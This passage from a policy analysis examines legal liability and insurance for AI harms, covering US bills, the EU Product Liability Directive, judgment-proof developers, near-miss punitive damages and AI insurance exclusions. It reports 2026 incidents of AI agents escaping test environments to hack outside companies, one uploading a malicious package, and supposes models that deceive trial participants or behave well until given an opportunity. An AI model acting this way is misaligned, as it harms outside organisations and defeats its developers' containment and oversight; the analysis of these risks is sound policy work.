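Other developers had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. News outlets also reported break-ins by a Meta model, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during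 testing* (CNN, 2026), and by Google's Gemini, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026).

The organisations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part in any test. They bore the immediate costs of finding out what the agents had reached, repairing their systems and checking their data. No victim appears to have sued a developer or received compensation by early December 2026. Some may have preferred to cooperate, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the attack with Hugging Face.

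A victim that did sue would face two obstacles described earlier. The developer had not sold the model under test, which rules out most products liability claims, and negligence law seldom compensates financial losses such as the wages of staff who investigate a break-in. The main American hacking law offers little help because it requires proof of intent, as *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains. A developer whose agent escapes by accident did not intend the break-in, and nobody can sue the agent itself because it is not a person.

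Experts disagree about how serious this gap is. According to Stanciuc, Weil, the law professor who favours strict liability, warns that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports a more optimistic view from Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, at the September hearing. Ohm described state tort law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, though he too urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. The two views are partly compatible, because a patient injured when a hospital's equipment fails has a plausible claim under existing law, while a company that has only spent money on cleaning up may have none.

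Even with better rules on financial loss, ordinary damages would still depend on the harm that actually happened. If a break-in cost its victim $1 million, a developer that paid the full amount would lose only a twentieth of the $20 million yearly cost of the safeguard, even if the same failure could have caused a $10 billion accident. Liability for small break-ins will not make the safeguard worth buying unless they are very frequent.

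### What the administration and Congress have proposed

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules, so gaps in liability law matter more. On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that he would not support exempting AI developers from liability. He argued that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, Pringle reported that Bessent had also ruled out the government acting as a "liability shield" (2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

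Refusing an exemption only preserves the claims that victims already have. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue or on how careful a developer must be. Three proposals in Congress would partly answer these questions.

| Proposal | Who could use it | When the developer would be liable | Status |
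|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general | It made a defective or unreasonably dangerous AI system, failed to warn of a danger or broke an express promise about the system | Senators introduced it in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Victims of hacking, and federal and state prosecutors | It failed to take reasonable steps to prevent hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Senators introduced it around 1 October 2026 |
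| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | People harmed by AI agents, including third parties | Its agent caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Representative Trahan released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026 |

None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

#### The AI LEAD Act

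The AI LEAD Act came before the break-ins and responded mainly to the deaths of young chatbot users. Its sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat. In a press release from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car whose maker the parents can sue.

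The AI LEAD Act would settle the question in the Garcia case by treating AI systems as products nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarises its provisions in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Developers could not use contracts to waive customers' rights under the Act. A deployer that substantially modified a system, or intentionally misused it, would face the same liability as a developer. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the victim could recover from the deployer instead. That rule would give businesses a reason to check whether their AI suppliers could pay damages.

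The bill defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that builds a system for its own use, so unlike ordinary products liability, it might cover an accident during internal testing. But the summary lists individuals and groups of individuals among those who can sue, not companies. If courts read the list literally, a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on an attorney general to bring the case.

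#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, deals directly with hacking by AI agents. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill.

As 葉 describes the bill, an agent's operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage through hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew or should have known that an agent could hack. A developer testing its own agent might fall under both rules.

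This would remove much of the difficulty over intent. It could also help victims recover financial losses, because the Act already lets hacking victims recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, as well as revenue lost while a service was down. But courts would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, and they might again defer to industry custom. The threat of prison might make executives more cautious than the threat of damages alone, though prosecutors would need strong evidence to convict.

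#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the proposal that comes closest to strict liability for harm to outsiders, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care.

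Such a rule would give the developer in the running example a reason to install the safeguard even if none of its rivals had, provided that the rule covered agents under test and victims recovered at least two thirds of their losses. The case for caution about strict liability applies here too, since the rule could also discourage useful agents.

It is uncertain whether any of the three proposals will pass. Roll Call reports that Hawley's support for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party, and that many other Republicans worry about falling behind China. Other proposals would combine liability with regulation. One would protect developers from lawsuits in return for certification. Another, a Senate draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), would impose a duty of care.

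### Europe's new product liability law

In 2024 the European Union adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover products marketed before then. Each member state has to write the new rules into its own law, so some details will vary between countries.

The directive treats software, expressly including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or on the developer's servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect hobbyists who publish small applications. It still covers commercial products that incorporate such software.

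A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. To make this easier, the directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A victim might therefore win without explaining what happened inside the model.

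Bystanders as well as customers can claim under the directive, but it protects only individuals, not companies. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim under the directive.

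These limits would exclude much of the damage from a large cyberattack. If the hospital in the earlier example were in Europe, its injured patients could claim, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its lost income or the cost of its ruined equipment. Suppose the directive covered only $2 billion of the $10 billion in damage. Even if every eligible victim recovered in full, the safeguard would reduce the developer's expected payments by only $6 million a year, far less than the $20 million the safeguard costs.

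Two defences further limit liability under the directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would probably protect a developer whose model escaped from an internal test. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence weakens the incentive to discover unknown dangers, and Weil expects that incentive to be one of the main benefits of strict liability.

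A companion law might have helped some of the victims the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue a careless developer or user of AI under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used these rules, for any loss that national law compensates. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European company that loses money when someone else's AI agent breaks into its systems must therefore rely on its contracts or its country's ordinary liability law.

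## When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

A court can order a developer to pay $10 billion, but it cannot collect money that the developer does not have. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so takes no more care than if the harm were $30,000. For a company with assets *A* that might cause a loss *L* with probability *p*, the expected payment is

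*p* × the smaller of *A* and *L*.

Suppose the developer in the running example has $5 billion of assets and is strictly liable for the whole $10 billion accident. It expects to pay 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million a year, without the safeguard and 0.2%, or $10 million, with it. The safeguard therefore saves the developer only $15 million a year but still costs $20 million, so the developer goes without it, even though every victim has a sound legal claim. The developer would need about $6.7 billion of assets for the safeguard to pay for itself.

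Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence. A developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so installing the safeguard would remove the whole $25 million, not just part of it. Assets of $4 billion would then be enough. But this works only if courts recognise that reasonable care includes the safeguard, and they may not while no rival uses it.

A company also has no financial reason to limit damage beyond what it can pay. The developer with $5 billion would lose all of it in either a $10 billion accident or a $10 trillion one, so a precaution that cut the damage from $10 billion to $6 billion would save it nothing. In an essay for Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation for those deaths would bankrupt the developer, which would then have no financial reason to care whether more people died.

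However, being judgment-proof also makes care slightly less expensive for a company, because victims might otherwise have taken the money it spends on care. Trout notes that this hardly matters when an accident is unlikely. In the example, it would reduce the effective cost of the $20 million safeguard by about $40,000.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

Companies appear to arrange their affairs so that victims have little to collect. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The delay gives a company time to hand its dangerous work to a separate firm with few assets. They linked changes in American liability rules in the early 1970s to a rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. However, counting new firms does not show whether they were less careful than the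 companies they replaced.

Research on oil and gas wells comes closer to measuring the harm. When a well stops producing, its owner has to plug it to prevent leaks, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises research by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, who followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Among wells that were no longer producing, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Wells that went to small companies were the least likely to be plugged. Some of these sales may have made sense, since a small company with low costs can sometimes keep an old well running longer.

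Texas tried to remedy this problem with a 2001 law that required every oil and gas company to post a bond, a form of private insurance against environmental costs that the company might leave unpaid. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the price on a company's finances and safety record. The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when its annual licence was next due for renewal, in a month that the state regulator had assigned. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this staggered start to compare companies that already had bonds with companies that did not yet need them, and also examined trends before and after the change.

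| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the smallest fifth of companies leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Share of the largest fifth leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells that departing companies abandoned without plugging | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | | Down about 69% |

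Blowouts fell by 51% relative to the trend in neighbouring Louisiana, but this result is the least certain because Boomhower had only statewide totals and could not match each blowout to a company. Part of the overall improvement came because careless companies closed and larger companies with better records took over most of their production.

The largest fifth of companies hardly changed their behaviour, presumably because they already expected to pay for the damage they caused. A company needed only about $1 million in annual revenue to be in this group, but even a company that small had reason to be careful if it could pay to clean up its own wells. Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof likewise depends on how its assets compare with the harm it might do.

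### Can the leading AI developers pay?

Trout and Weil are mostly discussing harms of different sizes, which is why they appear to disagree about this. Trout asks whether a developer could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they clearly could. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of their value lay in software and staff, and creditors cannot seize employees, who can leave for a rival.

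Trout concluded that other problems, such as the race for market share, distort developers' decisions more than a lack of assets does. This was a change of mind from Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which described an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and proposed that the government charge developers a fee based on the risk they create. That paper was about disasters too large to insure, including human extinction.

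The case that the leading developers could pay $20 billion has since become stronger. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI is less secure and might have to ask investors for the money, because its quarterly operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

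Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, which is about nine times Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. A catastrophe that AI made possible could cost as much or more.

| Size of the harm | Could a leading developer pay? |
|---|---|
| $1 million, such as a small break-in | Yes, easily |
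| $10 billion to $20 billion, such as the accident in the running example | The richest could, but a smaller start-up probably could not |
| $1 trillion | Only by giving up most or all of the company |
| $16 trillion, a loss on the scale of COVID-19 | No, and at least eight ninths would go unpaid |

Even the last row probably overstates what victims could collect, because it counts the company's whole valuation as money available to them. A valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe those out. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week without any disaster, as Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). If a catastrophe destroyed 80% of a $1.75 trillion company's value, $350 billion would remain for the victims, about 2% of a $16 trillion loss.

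The owners would lose the other 80% too, so they could still fear a catastrophe even if victims recovered very little. Trout similarly criticizes the standard theory for counting only a company's current assets and ignoring the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. But the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. A precaution that cuts the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000 would prevent $160 million of expected harm, but it would reduce the expected losses of a $1.75 trillion company's owners by at most $17.5 million.

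### Charging for a catastrophe that nearly happened

Shavell discusses several remedies for judgment-proof companies. A legislature can require them to buy insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. It can also make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, which would stop a developer from avoiding liability by moving its most dangerous tests into a subsidiary with no money. But no company or insurer could pay damages of $16 trillion. Safety regulation and criminal penalties do not depend on a company's wealth, though regulators first have to know which precautions to require.

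Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation in order to punish or deter. Weil would have courts award them after a near miss, an incident that did limited harm but could have been a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer's conduct creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but a court could collect almost none of the $10 trillion after the event. Suppose the same conduct also creates a 1% chance each year of a near miss. For the developer to expect to pay $10 million a year, it must pay $1 billion for each near miss ($10 million divided by 1%).

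A developer with $5 billion of assets would leave half of the $10 billion accident unpaid. That unpaid half has an expected cost of $25 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it. If near-miss damages made the developer pay for this risk as well, the safeguard would save it another $15 million a year, bringing the total saving to $30 million a year, and the developer would buy it.

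Several victims may sue over the same system, and some accidents say more about the risk of catastrophe than others do. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* therefore gives a formula for each victim's award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ).

- *S* is the victim's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from the developer's conduct for which no court could collect compensation.
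- *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is all the harm that the conduct was expected to cause and that the developer could pay for.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the first risk also halve the second, *E*ₚ is 1. If they reduce the second by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of the same measure across all the harms the developer could pay for.

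Because of the last fraction, the largest awards go to victims of accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe. Someone harmed by an AI agent that broke out of its test environment would receive more than someone who suffered an equal loss from a wrong answer about tax.

Weil applies the idea to an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The drug causes 100 of them $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so *N* is $2 billion. Each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

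The example divides *N* by the harm that actually happened, whereas the formula uses expected harm, and the difference could be large. If there was only a 10% chance that the system would misbehave in a way that led to a lawsuit, a developer facing a $2 billion award would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. Juries would therefore need to estimate the chance of the near miss as well as the chance of the catastrophe.

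### Legal limits and uncertain odds

American courts could not easily make such awards today. They normally require proof that the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could provide. The constitutional right to due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be lawful. The awards in the clinical trial are 200 times the compensation. Awards of nine times the compensation would give the patients $90 million in total, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

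Weil replies that some precedents allow higher multiples, and that the awards fit the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter. State courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But a statute cannot override the Constitution, so for the awards to stand, the Supreme Court would probably have to accept that a catastrophe that did not happen can justify a large multiple.

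Juries would also have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. Weil suggests starting with tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of taking it, and another the chance that a capable model would do so. If the first chance is 10% and the second is one in 100,000, the chance of catastrophe by that route is one in a million. Adding up the chances for all the routes gives a minimum estimate of the total risk, since testers may have missed some routes.

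The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or releasing the model. That is difficult after an accident, because the danger then looks more obvious than it was. Expert witnesses may not help much, because they disagree widely. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%, while one in ten put it at 25% or more. A jury would face the narrower question of what one system might have done, but there is little reason to expect experts to agree more closely on that.

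Weil replies that any policy for reducing the risk, including regulation, depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil adds that juries need not be precise. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out as long as juries are not biased on average.

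The first reply is persuasive, but the second is weaker because nobody can check whether juries are right on average about one-in-a-million events. If a jury put the chance in the simple case at one in 100 million, it would award $10 million instead of $1 billion. Errors also do not cancel out when a developer cannot pay the highest awards.

The remedy depends on near misses being fairly common. A developer with assets *A* can pay the necessary award only if the yearly chance of a near miss is at least *N* ÷ *A*. If *N* is $10 million and the developer has $5 billion in assets, that chance must be at least 0.2%. If near misses were as rare as the catastrophe, the award for each would have to be $10 trillion, and the developer would again be judgment-proof.

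The damages for a risk of extinction would be especially hard to collect. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. At that value, the lives of eight billion people are worth $80,000 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion. If a near miss had a 1% chance of occurring, the damages for one would have to be $8 trillion to match that expected loss.

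### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that near-miss damages would not deter a catastrophe that came without warning. A model might behave well until it had the opportunity to do great harm, or a terrorist might succeed at the first attempt in using one to make a biological weapon. Weil sees no strong reason to think warnings will be rare, but that is not evidence that they will be common. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence about one kind of danger, agents that escape their developers' control, but little about how often a biological attack would follow a smaller incident.

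Near-miss damages could also encourage developers to prevent near misses without making serious harm less likely. For example, a developer might train its model not to commit small, easily noticed frauds without making it any less likely to attempt something worse. If this halved the yearly chance of a near miss to 0.5%, the formula would double the award to $2 billion, and the developer would still expect to pay $10 million a year. But a jury that did not know near misses had become rarer might keep the award at $1 billion, which would save the developer $5 million a year. A developer that eliminated near misses would pay no near-miss damages, however dangerous its model remained.

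Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones, but expects many precautions to reduce both. Weil's 2026 article gives the examples of better protection against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents. This is plausible for the safeguard in the running example, since an agent that cannot leave its test environment cannot cause a break-in of any size. It is less plausible for training a model to avoid the particular kinds of misbehaviour its developer has noticed.

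### Making rivals pay the rest

Under Friedman's proposal, called shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would pay whatever the responsible company could not. Friedman modeled this on the guaranty associations in American states, through which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails. Riskier developers would pay a larger share. Friedman would estimate each company's riskiness from measures such as its computing power and AI revenue, much as the federal agency that insures bank deposits uses financial data to set the fees it charges banks.

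Suppose there are five developers like the one in the running example, each strictly liable and with $5 billion of assets. If one causes the $10 billion accident, it pays $5 billion and the other four pay $1.25 billion each. Every developer therefore benefits from its rivals' precautions. A developer that installs the safeguard cuts its own expected payments by $15 million a year and those of the other four by $3.75 million each, or $15 million between them.

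No developer would buy the safeguard alone, because it would still spend $20 million to save $15 million. But if all five agreed to install it, each would spend $20 million and save $30 million, half from its own safeguard and half from its rivals'. Without shared liability, the same agreement would leave each developer $5 million a year worse off.

Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety research and perhaps setting up a jointly owned insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Developers could also change these arrangements faster than regulators could rewrite their rules. The scheme would work alongside ordinary insurance, which would pay first.

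The proposal relies on developers being able to check and influence what their rivals do, but they guard their research closely. An agreement between competitors could also breach antitrust law, so Weil suggests that some exemptions may be needed. And if a developer's share of the bill depends only on computing power and revenue, installing a safeguard does not reduce it, so a careful company could pay as much for a rival's disaster as a careless company of the same size.

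Sharing the cost among developers would also leave much of the largest losses unpaid. Five developers worth $1.75 trillion each would together be worth $8.75 trillion, a little over half the cost of a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19. They would probably be worth far less by the time they had to pay, because a disaster that destroyed confidence in one AI company would reduce the value of the others.

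## How insurers set conditions for covering AI

Liability insurance lets a developer pay a yearly premium instead of facing an uncertain court award. The insurer pays victims' claims up to an agreed amount, so careless customers cost it money and it has a reason to demand safeguards. It sets those demands through underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions.

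*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers could underwrite AI agents, though much of it is a proposal rather than current practice. Trout and two co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would gain if insurers followed the plan. Other co-authors include staff of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse every claim.

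### From application to claim

An insurer would start with an application, asking whether an AI system deals with customers, whether it acts or only recommends actions, and how closely people supervise it. The insurer would also ask who manages AI risk and how much they know. For example, the people responsible might know the "rule of two", which limits an agent to two of three permissions: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and sending information out or changing important systems. An agent with all three could follow an instruction hidden in a web page and send private files to a thief.

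To answer an insurer's questions well, a company may have to put someone in charge of AI risk and start recording test results and near misses. A company that can't get insurance may lose sales to large customers that expect their suppliers to have it.

Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so Trout and colleagues also want a **technical evaluation**. Benchmarks compare a system with others on standard tasks, while performance evaluations measure how often it fails at its actual job. Red-teamers attack the system to see how badly it can fail. Chaos testers break one part, such as one agent in a team, to see whether the fault spreads. In the running example, an insurer could hire specialists to check whether the developer's model can get out of its test environment. If it can, the developer might have to fix the weakness before cover begins.

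The insurer then sets the premium. Trout and colleagues propose a formula based on how much an incident would cost, how likely it is and how heavily the company uses AI. The insurer adjusts the result for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers will claim at once, and adds a profit margin.

Suppose the developer is strictly liable for the $10 billion accident and has insurance for all of it. The insurer expects to pay $50 million a year without the safeguard and $20 million with it. Leaving aside expenses and profit, an insurer that can see the safeguard can cut the annual premium by up to $30 million. With the full cut, the developer spends $20 million a year on the safeguard and comes out $10 million ahead. An insurer that bases the premium on the developer's revenue would not cut it, so the developer would lose $20 million a year by installing the safeguard.

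A premium discount may be too small to cover the cost of a safeguard. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. On a $50 million premium, a 40% discount would just cover a $20 million safeguard, while a 25% discount would leave the developer $7.5 million short.

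A **deductible** is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays. It preserves some incentive to be careful even if the insurer cannot see what the company does. With a $1 billion deductible, the safeguard would save the developer $3 million a year in expected payments. For the deductible alone to justify the safeguard, it would have to reach about $6.7 billion, leaving only a third of the loss insured.

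The **limit** is the most the insurer will pay, and it restricts the discount the insurer can offer. If the limit is $50 million, the safeguard cuts the insurer's expected payment from $250,000 a year to $100,000, so the insurer can afford a discount of at most $150,000, even if it is sure the safeguard works.

An **exclusion** removes a kind of loss from the policy. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies for deployers exclude losses caused by a failure in the underlying model, because one such failure could affect thousands of policyholders at once. To apply this exclusion, an insurer has to distinguish a fault in the model from a deployer's mistake. It might run the same prompt on the model alone, which gives it a reason to require detailed logs. The exclusion also gives deployers a reason to choose their models carefully, though they cannot repair a model. It may reduce the pressure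 on the model's developer, because without it, an insurer that paid for such a failure could often try to recover the money from the developer.

**Monitoring** continues after the policy begins. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating tests about every three months and charging more, or refusing to renew, if a company leaves problems unfixed. Eventually, model developers and cloud companies could send insurers data about policyholders, such as whether a deployer has switched off its content filters. This would encourage deployers to keep their safeguards on, but insurers would learn much less about the developers supplying the data.

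When a company makes a claim, the insurer compares what happened with what the company said it was doing. It may refuse to pay if the company misdescribed its safeguards or let a required certificate lapse. Companies therefore have a reason to maintain their safeguards and keep records showing that they did.

But an insurer can also save money by making harm harder to prove. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. Trout, writing alone, considers this kind of legal manoeuvring the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. Clearer and stricter liability would help, because it would leave lawyers less to argue about and make preventing harm the better investment.

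### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

Insurance can also make companies less careful, because a company has less reason to prevent a loss that someone else will bear. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout uses "net regulatory effect" to mean the amount by which insurance reduces harm, minus the harm that moral hazard adds.

A developer that has $20 billion of assets and is strictly liable for the $10 billion accident would install the safeguard if it had no insurance. If it had full insurance with a premium based on its revenue, it would leave the safeguard out, and expected harm would rise by $30 million a year. If the insurer priced the safeguard correctly, the developer would install it, just as it would without insurance, so the insurance would have no net regulatory effect.

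Without insurance, a developer with only $5 billion of assets would not install the safeguard. If it had full insurance at a premium that reflected the safeguard, the developer would install it, and expected harm would fall by $30 million a year. Insurance helps here because the developer's limited assets had already distorted its decision.

Trout lists several distortions that insurers might correct.

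| Distortion | Why a company takes too little care | How an insurer could help |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment-proofness | It cannot lose more than it owns | Charge each year for the whole insured loss |
| Competition | Safety research has high initial costs and also benefits rivals | Fund research that all its customers can use |
| Poor information | Buyers cannot tell which products are safe | Test products and back the result with its own money |
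| Shared reputation | An accident at one company harms the whole industry, but that company bears only part of the damage | Hold all the companies to common rules |
| Financial distress | A company struggling to survive neglects rare dangers | Make safeguards a condition of cover |
| Expected bailouts | It expects the government to pay for a disaster | Charge it in advance for that loss |
| Overconfidence | Its leaders underestimate dangers they have never experienced | Make its own estimate of the risk |
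| Short-term management | Managers may leave before a rare accident happens | Turn a distant loss into a cost this year |

Trout expects the greatest benefit for large accidents that harm third parties, where customer pressure is weakest. Overconfidence is a particular concern in a race to build powerful AI, since the fastest company may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

The companies that most need an insurer to set safety conditions may not want to buy insurance. The developer with $5 billion of assets expects to pay $25 million a year if it has neither insurance nor the safeguard, while full insurance and the safeguard together would cost it at least $40 million. Trout therefore thinks governments would probably have to make developers buy cover for catastrophes.

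### Policies that cover AI without mentioning it

Most insurers have not yet set any conditions for AI. Many ordinary business policies neither name nor exclude it, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never considered. This is known as silent cover. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to risks from AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026.

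Silent cover creates moral hazard without the benefits of underwriting, because an insurer that has not noticed it is covering AI does not ask about safeguards, test them or offer a discount for them. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and the underwriters may have chosen unusually careful customers, but the gap suggests that many insurers have not looked closely at how their customers manage AI risk.

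Insurers had the same problem with hacking. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Arising Out of AI?* that about 20 years ago, insurers found that their ordinary policies were covering cyber losses they had never priced. They responded by excluding these losses from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber policies, and they are now starting to do the same for AI.

### The 2026 exclusions

In January 2026 Verisk introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims by outsiders. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms for American insurers.

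| Form | What it excludes if the loss arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including computer code. This definition does not distinguish between a chatbot that drafts an advert and an agent that can break into a computer.

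The phrase "arising out of" could also apply broadly. If a company uses AI to investigate a workplace accident and the AI's faulty advice contributes to another injury, an insurer may be able to refuse the claim (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

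It is unclear how many insurers use the forms. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write them, told Insurance Journal that he did not know. Rosanes reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the forms, or their own equivalents, by April 2026. A review of state filings found 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. That figure counts records rather than insurers or policies, and a filing does not show how many customers have the exclusion in their contracts.

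Some insurers may hold back from broad AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that such exclusions could make policies less attractive now that most businesses use AI. Other insurers might prefer to cover the risk for an extra premium. Berkley, by contrast, has an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and claims against directors. It removes cover for claims over the use or development of AI, and even over a company's AI policies and procedures.

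### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

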